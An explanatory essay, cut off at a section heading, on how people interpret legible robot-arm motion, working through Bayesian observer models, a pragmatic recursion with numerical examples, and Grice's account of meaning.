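# How people interpret a robot they know is trying to be legible: nested beliefs, their cost and their pitfalls

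## What is legible robot motion, and what does it assume about the person watching?

Legible robot motion lets a person watching the robot tell early on what it is going for. The usual example is a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles that stand close together on a table. The direct paths to the two bottles run almost side by side for most of their length, so if the arm takes one of them, the person can't tell until late which bottle it will pick up. If the arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle and swings out to the right before curving in, she can tell almost at once. The hand travels further, but she can start sooner on her own part of the job, such as reaching for the other bottle. Lights or speech could also show the robot's goal, but motion is sometimes the only channel a robot has, as the roboticist Anca Dragan points out in her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*.

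The usual method for planning legible motion assumes that the person watching sees the movement only as an attempt to reach a bottle by a short route. This assumption doesn't hold for someone who knows that the robot arm is bending its path for her benefit.

### Legibility and predictability

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the definitions that later work still uses. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal from the motion quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. They compare this to handwriting. People make an effort to write clearly when someone else has to read the page, but fall back on their usual scrawl in a diary. The scrawl is predictable because a friend who opened the diary would expect it.

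A robot that moves as expected sometimes makes its goal clear, but not always. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, describe legible and predictable motion in terms of probability. Legible motion maximises the probability of the goal given the motion, while predictable motion maximises the probability of the motion given the goal. The two coincide when efficient motion toward the true goal would be very unlikely under any other goal. For example, a robot rolling toward one end of a corridor is both legible and predictable, because a robot heading for the other end wouldn't move that way.

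Two bottles side by side are the opposite case. Nearly all of the direct path to one would also make sense as a path to the other, so a fully predictable motion gives the observer little information about the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa scored two reaches by HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, on scales from 0 to 1. The bent reach scored lower than the direct one on predictability (0.42 against 0.54) but higher on legibility (0.67 against 0.63). The closer together the goals are, the more the path has to bend to show which one is the target. If there is a bottle on each side of the target, however, the direct reach is the most legible, because a bend either way would point to a neighbour.

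### The observer inside the planner

To plan a legible path the robot needs a stand-in for the person, something that takes the first part of a path and returns a probability for each goal. Dragan and Srinivasa build theirs on a principle from developmental psychology, the principle of rational action, which holds that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. They soften it so that inefficient motion is unlikely but still possible:

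$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory that ends at the goal $G$, and $C[\xi]$ is its cost, which grows with inefficiency. Path length could serve as the cost, but Dragan and Srinivasa's examples use half the squared speed, summed over the motion. The lowest-cost trajectory is the most probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. This is the noisy-rational model, which many papers call the Boltzmann model.

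Some versions add a parameter for the amount of noise. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to a person's choices and multiplies the value of each option by a "rationality coefficient" $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always picking the best option. Goyal and colleagues divide the cost by a number $\lambda$ that stands for a pedestrian's inattention. As $\lambda$ grows, her modelled belief approaches one in which every goal is equally likely.

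Bayes' rule then turns the model around, from the probability of a motion given a goal to the probability of a goal given the motion so far. After an approximation that replaces all possible continuations of the path by the cheapest one, Dragan and Srinivasa arrive at

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

$S$ is the starting position, $Q$ is where the hand is now, and $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path between them. $V_G(Q)$ and $V_G(S)$ are the costs of the lowest-cost routes to $G$ from $Q$ and from $S$. $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought $G$ was before the hand moved, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ along the observed path with the cost of the most efficient route from the start. A goal is plausible if the observed path adds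 little to the cost of reaching it.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, $G^*$, over the whole motion:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

$\xi(t)$ is the position at time $t$, and $f(t)$ sets how much each moment counts. A common choice is $f(t) = T - t$, with $T$ the duration of the motion, which puts three quarters of the weight on the first half. The planner starts from the most efficient path and adjusts it in small steps that each raise the score. The exaggerated bend in the arm's path results from this optimisation and isn't explicitly programmed.

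An example shows why. Suppose the cost is path length, with one unit per 10 cm, and two bottles stand 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Both are equally likely targets at the start. When the hand has moved 10 cm forward on the direct path to the right-hand bottle, the formula gives that bottle a probability of 54%. If the hand is instead 10 cm forward and 10 cm to the right, the probability is 65%. At 10 cm forward and 20 cm to the right, which is 10 cm further right than the bottle, it is 75%, but a path through that point is about 31% longer than the direct one. If the gap between the bottles is halved, the direct reach gives only 51% at the same stage.

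In the formula, the cost of the path so far, $C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$, is the same for every goal, so it cancels when $Z$ normalises the probabilities. This leaves how much closer the hand has come to each goal. The modelled observer compares goals by how well they account for the hand's position, whether it got there by a sensible route or an absurd one, so she cannot notice when the robot is moving oddly.

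In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) use the same formula, but their explanation doesn't quite match it. They correctly observe that a path can raise the probability of the true goal either by being predictable for that goal or by being unpredictable for the others. They then describe an observer who sees an unexpected movement, looks for an explanation, and finds it in the true goal. People may well reason this way, but the formula has no step in which surprise prompts a search for an explanation.

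### What the robot thinks the person thinks

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others "theory of mind", and number its orders by how many beliefs are nested. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* applies these orders to legible planning. An observer who thinks that the robot's goal is the right-hand bottle is using a first-order theory of mind. A robot that plans legibly needs a second-order one, in which the robot thinks that [the observer thinks that the robot's goal is the right-hand bottle]. For the robot, "thinks" is shorthand for having software that models the observer's inference and chooses motions by their effect on that model. An observer who knows that the robot plans this way is using a third-order theory of mind, because she thinks about what the robot thinks she thinks.

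*Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) emphasises that the robot can only estimate what the person infers. *SLOT-V* (2022) adds that for earlier planners, engineers wrote these estimates by hand, assuming that people expect efficient motion. It proposes learning the observer model from data instead.

An estimate of this kind can be wrong about the cost, because the person may have a different idea of what counts as efficient for a machine with that body. Roboticists know this problem well. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected HERB to reach, they got five different answers. The estimate can also be wrong about what sort of agent the person takes the robot to be, and a better cost function won't fix that. Suppose the person has got used to how the arm moves, and the engineers lower the cost of curved paths to reflect this. The arm curves only because there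 is a second bottle on the table, and without that bottle the legible path is straight again. An ordinary cost depends on the path and not on which other goals were available, so it can't capture this pattern. A cost that did depend on the other goals in the right way would amount to the legibility score.

The planner departs from efficient motion on purpose, but it calculates the effect on an observer who still expects efficient motion. Dragan and Srinivasa write of legible motion that "rather than matching expectation, it manipulates it to convey intent". Their model assumes that the expectation stays the same while the robot exploits it. They recognise that the model fails when a path becomes too strange, because the person may think the robot is malfunctioning or pursuing some other aim, so they limit how inefficient the path can be. They do not list the possibility that the person correctly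 concludes that the arm is bending its path for her to see.

An ordinary user might know that the robot is trying to be legible, because she has read the manual or worked beside the arm for a week. Dragan's thesis lists among its open problems how a robot's communication should change over repeated interactions, which would give the user a chance to work out what the robot is doing. Yet the observer model has hardly changed. Yammanuru and colleagues (2026) and Goyal and colleagues (2026) both still have the observer infer the goal as if the robot were minimising a cost.

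None of this shows that the gap is harmful. In the two-bottle case, a bend to the right suggests the right-hand bottle whether she takes it as a clumsy reach or as a signal. She may reach the same conclusion for a different reason, and perhaps with more confidence than the planner calculated.

### The same question with the roles swapped

Researchers have asked what happens when the observed party knows about the inference, but mostly with the roles reversed, so that the person acts and the robot tries to infer what she wants. Dragan (2017) discusses this case in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, under the heading "What If the Human Knows the Robot is Learning?" If the person knows that the robot is learning from her, she will act differently than she would alone. Dragan notes that a gymnastics coach does not demonstrate a move the way she would perform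 it at the Olympics. An expert picks the actions with the highest reward, while a teacher picks those that make the learner most likely to infer the right reward. In Dragan's example, a map has two places of high reward. The expert walks to the nearer one, which leaves the robot unaware of the other, whereas the teacher visits both.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. They prove that expert behaviour is in general not the best way to teach the robot, and tell designers to expect users to depart from it. They also describe legible motion as an analogous problem.

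Later in the same write-up, Dragan discusses how people infer a robot's goals. In her example, a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles and exaggerates its motion to the right. She compares this to pragmatics, the study of how listeners go beyond the literal meaning of words by considering why a speaker chose them. But the person in her formulas still assumes the robot is simply pursuing its own reward, and Dragan does not ask what happens if the person knows the robot is communicating.

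Results from research on people teaching robots can help answer that question, but the roles are reversed. The robot is the observer when a person teaches it and the actor when it moves legibly. In both cases, engineers program the robot and have to guess at the person. A finding about which way of interpreting is safer can serve as a design rule in teaching, because engineers can program the robot to interpret that way. In legible motion the person does the interpreting, so the finding describes, at most, what would be good for the person to do.

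Four roles cover both settings. The literal actor, A0, pursues its goal efficiently, with some noise, and ignores who is watching. The literal observer, O0, infers the goal assuming she is watching A0. The legible actor, A1, chooses motion that helps O0 infer its goal, and the pragmatic observer, O1, infers the goal assuming she is watching A1. The standard planner is an A1 and so is built for an O0, but a person who knows the robot is trying to be legible is an O1.

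*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) presents the roles as a chain of formulas for a human actor and a robot observer. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) does much the same for people who demonstrate things to other people. The table applies the formulas to motion, and its last column gives the terms other papers use.

| Role | Rule | Names elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
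| Literal actor, A0 | $P_{A0}(\xi \mid G) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$ | Milli and Dragan: literal human; Ho and colleagues: instrumental actor; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: demonstration by expert |
| Literal observer, O0 | $P_{O0}(G \mid \xi) \propto P_{A0}(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$ | Milli and Dragan: literal robot; Ho and colleagues: literal observer |
| Legible actor, A1 | $P_{A1}(\xi \mid G) \propto P_{O0}(G \mid \xi)$ | Milli and Dragan, Fisac and colleagues: pedagogic human; Ho and colleagues: belief-directed demonstrator; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: instructive demonstration |
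| Pragmatic observer, O1 | $P_{O1}(G \mid \xi) \propto P_{A1}(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$ | Milli and Dragan: pedagogic robot; Fisac and colleagues: pragmatic robot; Ho and colleagues: pragmatic observer |

The rule for A1 fits a human teacher better than a robot. Milli and Dragan have the teacher favour demonstrations in proportion to how informative they are, since they think it unrealistic that a person would always find the best one. A legible planner, by contrast, searches for the best path, though it may get stuck on one that is only better than nearby paths.

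Papers also use the same terms differently. Fisac and colleagues use "pedagogic" for the actor, while Milli and Dragan use it for both the actor and the more sophisticated observer. Fisac and colleagues' pedagogic human and pragmatic robot also don't correspond exactly to A1 and O1. The human and robot are adapted to each other, in an equilibrium, whereas A1 is adapted to an observer who doesn't suspect that the actor is trying to be legible.

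## How does the observer's inference change once she takes the motion for a signal?

A person who knows that a robot arm bends its path for her benefit can ask how it would have moved to let her know it was going for the other bottle. The literal observer would not think to ask this. The answer changes how much she can infer from a bend in the path, and it also lets her infer something from a straight path.

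### The recursion

Write $m$ for a motion and $G$ for a goal. The literal observer O0, the legible actor A1 and the pragmatic observer O1 then follow from the literal actor A0 in three steps:

$$P_{O0}(G \mid m) = \frac{P_{A0}(m \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P_{A0}(m \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

$$P_{A1}(m \mid G) = \frac{P_{O0}(G \mid m)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{m'} P_{O0}(G \mid m')^{\alpha}}$$

$$P_{O1}(G \mid m) = \frac{P_{A1}(m \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P_{A1}(m \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

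The first line applies Bayes' rule to the literal robot, and the third applies it to the legible one. In the second line, the legible robot picks each motion with probability proportional to O0's belief in the true goal, now raised to a power $\alpha$.

The power $\alpha$ sets how strictly the robot prefers informative motions. At zero the robot picks at random, and at one it follows Milli and Dragan's rule. As $\alpha$ grows, A1 becomes more like a standard legible planner.

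The sum in the second line runs over all the motions the robot could have made, so the probability of any one motion depends on how informative the others would have been to O0. O1's inference therefore depends on those other motions too, and nearly everything new in her reasoning comes from this dependence.

### Three goals and three motions

Suppose a robot is heading for a goal on the left, in the centre or on the right, and all three are equally likely. It can curve left, go straight or curve right. The literal robot mostly goes straight wherever it is heading, with these probabilities:

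| Goal | Curves left | Goes straight | Curves right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Centre | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the probability of a right curve for each goal: 0.1 for left, 0.1 for centre and 0.3 for right. Because the goals are equally likely at the start, $P(G)$ cancels, and O0 only has to divide each number by the total, 0.5. After a right curve, she therefore assigns 0.20 to left, 0.20 to centre and 0.60 to right. The middle column adds up to 2.0, so a straight path gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. By symmetry, a left curve gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20.

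Now take a legible robot with a power of 2 that is heading right. It chooses its motion based on how strongly O0 would believe "right" after seeing it: 0.20 for a left curve, 0.30 for a straight path and 0.60 for a right curve. The squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which add up to 0.49. The robot therefore curves left with probability 4/49 (0.08), goes straight with probability 9/49 (0.18) and curves right with probability 36/49 (0.73).

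If the robot is heading for the centre, O0 assigns "centre" probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20 after the three motions. Their squares are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.24. The robot therefore goes straight with probability 0.16/0.24 (0.67) and curves each way with probability 0.04/0.24 (0.17). The probabilities for a robot heading left mirror those for one heading right.

O1 does with these new probabilities what O0 did with the old ones. For a right curve and a straight path she gets

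$$P_{O1}(\text{right} \mid \text{curve right}) = \frac{36/49}{4/49 + 1/6 + 36/49} \approx 0.75$$

$$P_{O1}(\text{centre} \mid \text{straight}) = \frac{4/6}{9/49 + 4/6 + 9/49} \approx 0.64$$

The next table sets the two observers' full beliefs side by side, in the order left, centre, right.

| Motion she sees | O0 believes | O1 believes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curve left | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 |
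| Straight | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.18, 0.64, 0.18 |
| Curve right | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.08, 0.17, 0.75 |

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of reasoning as repeatedly rescaling a table that both parties share. The observer rescales it so that her beliefs after each motion add up to one, and the actor rescales it so that the probabilities of the motions for each goal add up to one. On this account, many models of teaching and conversation differ mainly in how often they rescale the table and in the exponent they use.

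### Why a detour counts for more

After seeing the robot curve right, the literal observer gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.60, while the pragmatic observer, who takes the motion for a signal, gives it 0.75. The legible robot curves right on 73% of its trips to the right-hand goal, compared with 30% for the literal robot. Legible robots with other goals don't curve right much more often than literal ones do, so a right curve is stronger evidence for the right-hand goal when the robot is legible.

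Taking the motion for a signal also changes how the observer ranks the less likely goals. After a right curve, O0 considers left and centre equally likely. O1 thinks left is only half as likely as centre, because a robot heading left had a much clearer signal available, while a robot heading for the centre did not.

Ho and colleagues distinguish two effects of reading an action as communicative. In "inferential amplification", the observer reasons that if the actor wants her to believe something, it is probably true. In "deviation attribution", she explains an action that would otherwise look like a mistake by the actor's wish to inform her. Both effects appear in the example. Before she knows the goal, O0 expects a right curve on 17% of trips, while O1 expects one on 33%. O1 is therefore less surprised by the curve, and she also infers more from it.

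Ho and colleagues use the two effects to explain an experiment that Király and co-workers ran with infants in 2013. An experimenter touched an object with her head, which made the object light up. Her hands were either free or busy holding a blanket around her. When she had first made eye contact with the infants and called them by name, they copied the head touch more often if her hands had been free. When she hadn't engaged them, the researchers detected no such difference. It seems that when she could easily have used her hands, infants treated the awkward head touch as a lesson only if they thought it was meant for them.

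Ho and colleagues measured how much it helps adults to know that someone is communicating. Observers watched a person's route across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points, and judged which colours were safe. Telling observers that the person was trying to communicate raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.14. Showing them a route from someone who actually was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of 1.5. Both changes raised observers' confidence by about the same amount. Knowing about the intention therefore had a small effect on accuracy and a comparatively large one on confidence.

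Under these formulas, taking the motion for a signal doesn't always make a detour stronger evidence. If the power in the example is 1 instead of 2, O1 gives "right" a probability of only 0.56 after a right curve, which is lower than the literal observer's 0.60. The two observers agree at a power of about 1.2, and O1's probability reaches 0.93 at a power of 4. At a power of 1, the rule favours informative motions only weakly and doesn't penalise detours, so a robot heading for the centre curves right a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for the literal robot. An observer who thinks the robot is signalling only weakly should therefore learn less from a curve than one who thinks it isn't signalling at all.

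### What she learns when the robot goes straight

In the example, the inference changes more for a straight path, which looks uninformative, than for a curved one. After a straight path, O0 gives the centre a probability of 0.40 and O1 gives it 0.64. That raises the odds on the centre by a factor of 2.7, whereas the odds on the right-hand goal after a right curve only double. The inference from a straight path is also less sensitive to the power, and the centre still gets 0.48 when the power is 1.

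The reason is that a literal robot going right takes the straight path 60% of the time, while a legible one takes it only 18%. An observer who expects legibility can reason that a robot going right would probably have curved, so one that went straight probably isn't going right. The literal observer can't reason like this, because she thinks the robot has no reason to curve and only a small chance of doing so anyway.

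This matters most for the middle goal. A robot heading there has no helpful detour to make, so it can't raise O0's belief in that goal above 0.40. The same straight path raises O1's belief to 0.64. But O1 is relying on a policy she can't see in the motion itself, and if the robot wasn't trying to signal, she is overconfident.

Fisac and colleagues give an example with the roles swapped. A person wants to make soup, but the robot helping her starts by believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. If she had wanted salad, she would have done better to add spinach, so a robot that interprets her pragmatically takes the wait as a sign that she wants soup. If the robot interprets the same actions literally, it never works out the recipe.

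### Grice and the intention to be understood

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this kind of inference, though he was writing about meaning in general. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes telling someone something from merely getting them to think it. He argues that a speaker who means something intends to produce a belief in her audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". The audience has to recognize what she is trying to do, and that recognition has to help bring about the belief.

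His examples show why each part of the condition is needed. If I leave another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him, I intend the detective to form a belief, but I haven't told him anything, and my plan depends on his not noticing my intention. If I show a man a photograph of his wife with someone else, he may well recognise my intention, but the photograph would have made him suspicious even if he had found it by accident. If I draw him a picture of the same scene instead, whether he becomes suspicious depends on whether he thinks I am informing him or just doodling.

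By this standard, the bent reach of an ordinary legible planner is closer to the handkerchief than to the drawing, though the belief it produces is true. The planner does not rely on the observer recognizing why the reach is bent. A planner that did would need a model of O1, which is one level deeper.

Talking about a robot's intentions may seem odd, and Grice ran into the same problem with traffic lights. A red light means that the traffic is to stop. Grice found it unnatural to say that anybody, such as the local authority, meant this by the light's changing, but he still thought that the meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions. For a legible robot, the obvious candidates are the engineers who programmed it to make its goal clear.

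### From "some" to "not all"

Grice described the kind of reasoning a listener does but not how strongly she should believe the result. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's Rational Speech Acts model, the source of the recursion used above, gives a way to calculate this. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes the model's three parts. A literal listener knows only what sentences mean. A speaker chooses the sentence that will best inform this literal listener, and a pragmatic listener works backwards from the sentence to what such a speaker must have known.

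The standard example is the word "some". If a friend says that some of the apples are red, we conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they were. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, derive this conclusion from the model. Suppose there are three apples and the speaker has seen them all. After hearing "some are red", the literal listener considers one, two and three red apples equally likely, so the probability that all three are red is 1/3. After hearing "all are red", the listener gives that possibility a probability of 1.

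With a power of 2, a speaker who sees three red apples gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/9, so she says "some" only one time in ten. If one or two apples are red, "all" is false and she says "some" every time. If a pragmatic listener initially considers one, two and three red apples equally likely, hearing "some" lowers the probability of three from 33% to about 5%. The listener treats the absence of "all" as evidence, just as the observer treated the missing curve in the robot example.

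The model also predicts that the inference should disappear when the speaker couldn't have known that "all" was true, because her not saying it is then no evidence that it's false. Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this with 50 people. In one story, a woman called Laura had three letters that almost certainly contained cheques. She said how many she had looked at and that some of the letters had cheques inside. Participants then divided $100 among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, they didn't. This analysis excludes cases in which participants doubted Laura's account of what she knew.

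A robot's straight path is evidence against the right-hand goal only if the robot could have curved right and its planner was treating the other goals as possible. If its cameras have missed the other two bottles, it has no reason to curve.

### Does the inference work without words?

Dragan's thesis compares legible motion with language, treating the robot's path as an utterance and its goal as what the utterance refers to. A robot asking for help says "Hand me the table leg" if there is only one, and adds an adjective if there are several. The audience is literal in both cases, so the comparison leaves out O1.

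*Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (Bohn and Frank, 2025) tests the pragmatic listener's inference with bodily movements. A cartoon animal stands between two tables. One holds a single toy, and the other holds a copy of that toy and a different one. The animal turns to the table with two toys, and participants must give it the toy it wants. If it had wanted the duplicated toy, it could have made that clear by turning to the other table, so it presumably wants the different one. Guessing would lead participants to choose that toy 50% of the time, but they chose it 81% of the time when the animal only looked and 77% when it pointed, compared with 80% when it looked and also asked aloud.

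As with Laura's letters, participants didn't make the inference when the animal couldn't have known about the alternative. When a barrier hid the other table from the animal, they chose the different toy 51% of the time. They also didn't make it when the movement plainly wasn't deliberate. In one version, a tornado picked the animal up and set it down facing the two toys, and participants chose the different toy 53% of the time, compared with 80% when the animal turned by itself. When the animal turned on purpose but in response to a bell or a greeting, the results fell in between, and the difference from the ordinary case wasn't statistically reliable.

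These experiments come close to the case of the robot that goes straight, since participants used what the animal could have done but didn't. But the animal was openly making a request, and participants saw an on-screen caption with instructions to give it the toy it wanted. A robot arm moving toward a bottle has no caption, so the observer may have to work out whether it is signalling at all.

### Where motion differs from words

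Words have meanings by convention, and the literal listener starts from those. Motion gets its basic meaning from efficiency. A curve to the right suggests the right-hand goal because it would be wasteful on the way to the left-hand one. This removes an ambiguity that pure signals have. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who asks a robot for a red or a blue object by pressing a red or a blue button. Pressing blue for red and red for blue would work just as well if both parties expected it. A robot that curves right to show that it is going left would need a similar agreement, and it would also have to overcome the observer's initial, literal reading that it is going right.

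But motion rarely rules anything out. "All the apples are red" is false if one of them is green, whereas every motion in the three-goal example is possible for every goal. A curve is also more informative than a straight path only because of where the goals are. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suspects that inferences that depend on the setting in this way are weaker in language too. It would be very odd to say "some students passed" if you knew that all of them had. But if the only circle in view is blue and so is another object, "circle" identifies it better than "blue" does, yet he wouldn't be surprised to hear a speaker call it "blue". So an observer should probably put less weight on a missing curve than on a missing "all".

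Effort matters more as well. An extra word costs a speaker very little, while a detour takes time and energy and may bring the arm closer to an obstacle. Goyal and colleagues have their robot minimise a weighted sum of two costs, one for safety, efficiency and obstacle avoidance and another for failing to reveal its goal early. The rule for A1 given above has only the second kind. Goodman and Frank show how to add a term for the cost of an utterance, and the same can be done for motion:

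$$P_{A1}(m \mid G) \propto P_{O0}(G \mid m)^{\alpha}\,\exp(-\alpha\, c(m))$$

where $c(m)$ is the effort that $m$ takes. Suppose this effort halves the weight of each curve in the three-goal example. A right curve then gives "right" 0.79 instead of 0.75, and a straight path gives "centre" 0.56 instead of 0.64. If curves are so costly that the robot almost never makes them, a straight path tells O1 nothing, while a rare right curve gives "right" 0.85. So the more a detour costs, the more she should make of it when she sees one, and the less she should make of its absence. Goodman and Frank report that people do take such costs into account when interpreting messages, whether the sender pays in dollars or has to struggle with a slow on-screen keyboard. O1 needs some idea of how much effort the robot will spend on being understood, and nothing in a single motion tells her that.

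The observer also has to judge a path that is still incomplete, whereas the basic Rational Speech Acts model deals only with finished sentences. A missing signal is evidence only once the time for it has passed. Suppose that half of all the curves in the example, whatever the goal, begin only in the second half of the path. If the robot has gone straight up to the midpoint, O1's belief in the centre is 0.41 rather than 0.64, because a robot going right may not have started to curve yet. If she knows that the planner favours early evidence, as Goyal and colleagues' does, she can conclude sooner from a straight path that the robot is heading for the centre.

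Grice contrasts a policeman who stops a car by waving, which works only if the driver understands the wave, with one who stops it by standing in its way, which works regardless. A legible reach is a mixture of the two. The arm gets its bottle whatever the person thinks, and even a literal observer who sees it curve right gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.60. The straight path depends much more on being understood. An observer who doesn't realise that the robot would have curved to show her another goal sees only the shortest way forward, and she gives the correct goal a probability of 0.40, barely above the one in three she started with.

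## How can an observer tell a signal from a mistake, a hidden constraint or a bluff?

In the three-goal example, O0 is sure that the robot ignores her, and O1 is sure that it is trying to help her guess its goal. Someone who sees a robot arm reaching for one of several bottles on a table usually can't be sure of either. If the arm swings wide to the right, there are at least four possible explanations. The arm may be badly controlled. It may be avoiding something she can't see, such as a cable behind the table or a limit on how far its elbow bends. It may be showing her which bottle it is going for. Or it may be trying to make her guess wrong.

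The right-hand bottle is a good guess if the arm is showing her its goal, but a bad one if the arm is bluffing. If the arm is clumsy or avoiding a cable, she may learn very little from the swing about which bottle the arm is reaching for. So she has to work out the goal and the reason for the motion together.

### Two unknowns at once

Write $k$ for the kind of robot she is watching, which for now is either literal or legible. Bayes' rule gives her a probability for each combination of goal and kind:

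$$P(G, k \mid m) \propto P_k(m \mid G)\,P(G)\,P(k)$$

The first factor is how often a robot of kind $k$ makes the motion $m$ on its way to $G$. The other two are how likely the observer thought the goal and the kind were before seeing the motion. Ho and colleagues call someone who reasons like this an "uncertain pragmatic observer".

Suppose the observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be literal or legible, and then sees it curve right. A literal robot does this with probability 0.10, 0.10 or 0.30 if its goal is left, centre or right, and a legible one with probability 0.08, 0.17 or 0.73. These probabilities add up to 0.50 for the literal robot and 0.98 for the legible one, so the probability that the robot is legible rises from 0.50 to 0.98/1.48, or 0.66. The probability that its goal is the right-hand one is (0.30 + 0.73)/1.48, or 0.70, which is between O0's estimate of 0.60 and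 O1's of 0.75.

If the robot goes straight, the totals are 2.00 for the literal robot and 1.03 for the legible one, so the probability that it is legible falls to 0.34. The observer then gives the centre a probability of 0.48, compared with 0.40 from O0 and 0.64 from O1.

Because she is unsure whether the robot is signalling, she keeps about two thirds of the extra confidence that O1 has over O0 after a curve, but only about a third after a straight path. A curve makes it more likely that the robot is signalling, which in turn makes the curve stronger evidence of where the robot is going. A straight path is informative mainly because a legible robot would have curved if it were heading to either side, but seeing one also makes her doubt that the robot is legible.

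She can also judge whether the robot is legible from where it ends up. If it curves right and then arrives at the right-hand goal, the probability that it is legible rises to 0.71, and after three such trips in a row it reaches 0.94. If it curves right but arrives at the left-hand goal, the probability drops to 0.45, because a legible robot would hardly ever do that. If it goes straight to the right-hand goal, the probability drops to 0.23.

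A robot that moves straight may still be signalling. *Guiding Inference* proposes that people often signal their goals through efficient action alone. In the three-goal example, a legible robot heading for the centre goes straight two thirds of the time, so a straight trip that ends there lowers the probability that the robot is legible only from 0.50 to 0.45.

### When something else accounts for the curve

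When two causes could each have produced an effect, learning that one of them was present makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. A wet lawn suggests that it rained, but less so if the sprinkler is on.

If a box blocks the straight path, where both the observer and the robot can see it, every robot has to curve left or right. If the literal robot keeps its old preference between the two curves, it curves right with probability 0.75 when heading for the right-hand goal, 0.50 for the centre and 0.25 for the left. The legible robot's probabilities, worked out from these as before, are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. Both sets add up to 1.50, so the observer can't learn from a right curve whether the robot is legible, but she can still learn something about its goal, because both kinds of robot prefer the side they are heading for.

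| What she sees | Robot is legible | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curve right, nothing in the way | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Straight, nothing in the way | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Curve right, box on the straight path | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Curve right, boxes on every other path | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

People are less inclined to see a winding path as communication when obstacles make it necessary. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed participants videos of a moving point, told them it was a person walking, seen from above, and asked whether the person was moving in order to communicate with someone watching from overhead. In one experiment, 30 people rated winding paths either across open ground or between borders that made the same movements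 necessary. The average rating was 4.64 out of 7 in the open and 2.99 between the borders. A second group of 30 gave average ratings of 4.92 and 3.06. The more unusual the path, the more the borders lowered its rating. The blanket that kept the experimenter's hands busy gave infants a similar explanation for why she switched on a light with her head.

An obstacle she can't see is more of a problem, because she has to allow for it without knowing whether it's there. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that something hidden would force any robot to curve right. When she sees the robot curve right, that chance rises to 31%. The probability of the right-hand goal is then 0.58 instead of 0.70, and the probability that the robot is legible drops from 0.66 to 0.61. Robot arms have many such constraints. Few people know where the joint limits are, and a swing that looks like a deliberate gesture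 may be the only way the elbow can move.

Clumsiness is harder still to rule out. An erratic robot, which picks its motion at random, curves right on a third of its trips. The legible robot also curves right on a third of its trips, averaged over its three goals, and the literal robot on a sixth. One curve is therefore evidence against the literal robot, but it can't distinguish a legible robot from an erratic one. To do that, the observer has to see whether the curves match the goals. When going to the right-hand goal, the legible robot curves right 73% of the time and the erratic one 33% of the time. After three trips on which the robot curved toward the side where it ended up, the odds favour the legible robot over the erratic one by more than ten to one.

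This assumes she has some idea of how erratic the robot is. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger suggest in *Beyond rationality* that people expect each agent to be efficient relative to its own baseline, rather than holding all agents to the same standard. If so, a person used to a wobbly arm would need to see a larger swing before she suspected a signal. A person watching a new robot has no baseline for it, and may use the one she has for human arms.

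### Which movements do people take for signals?

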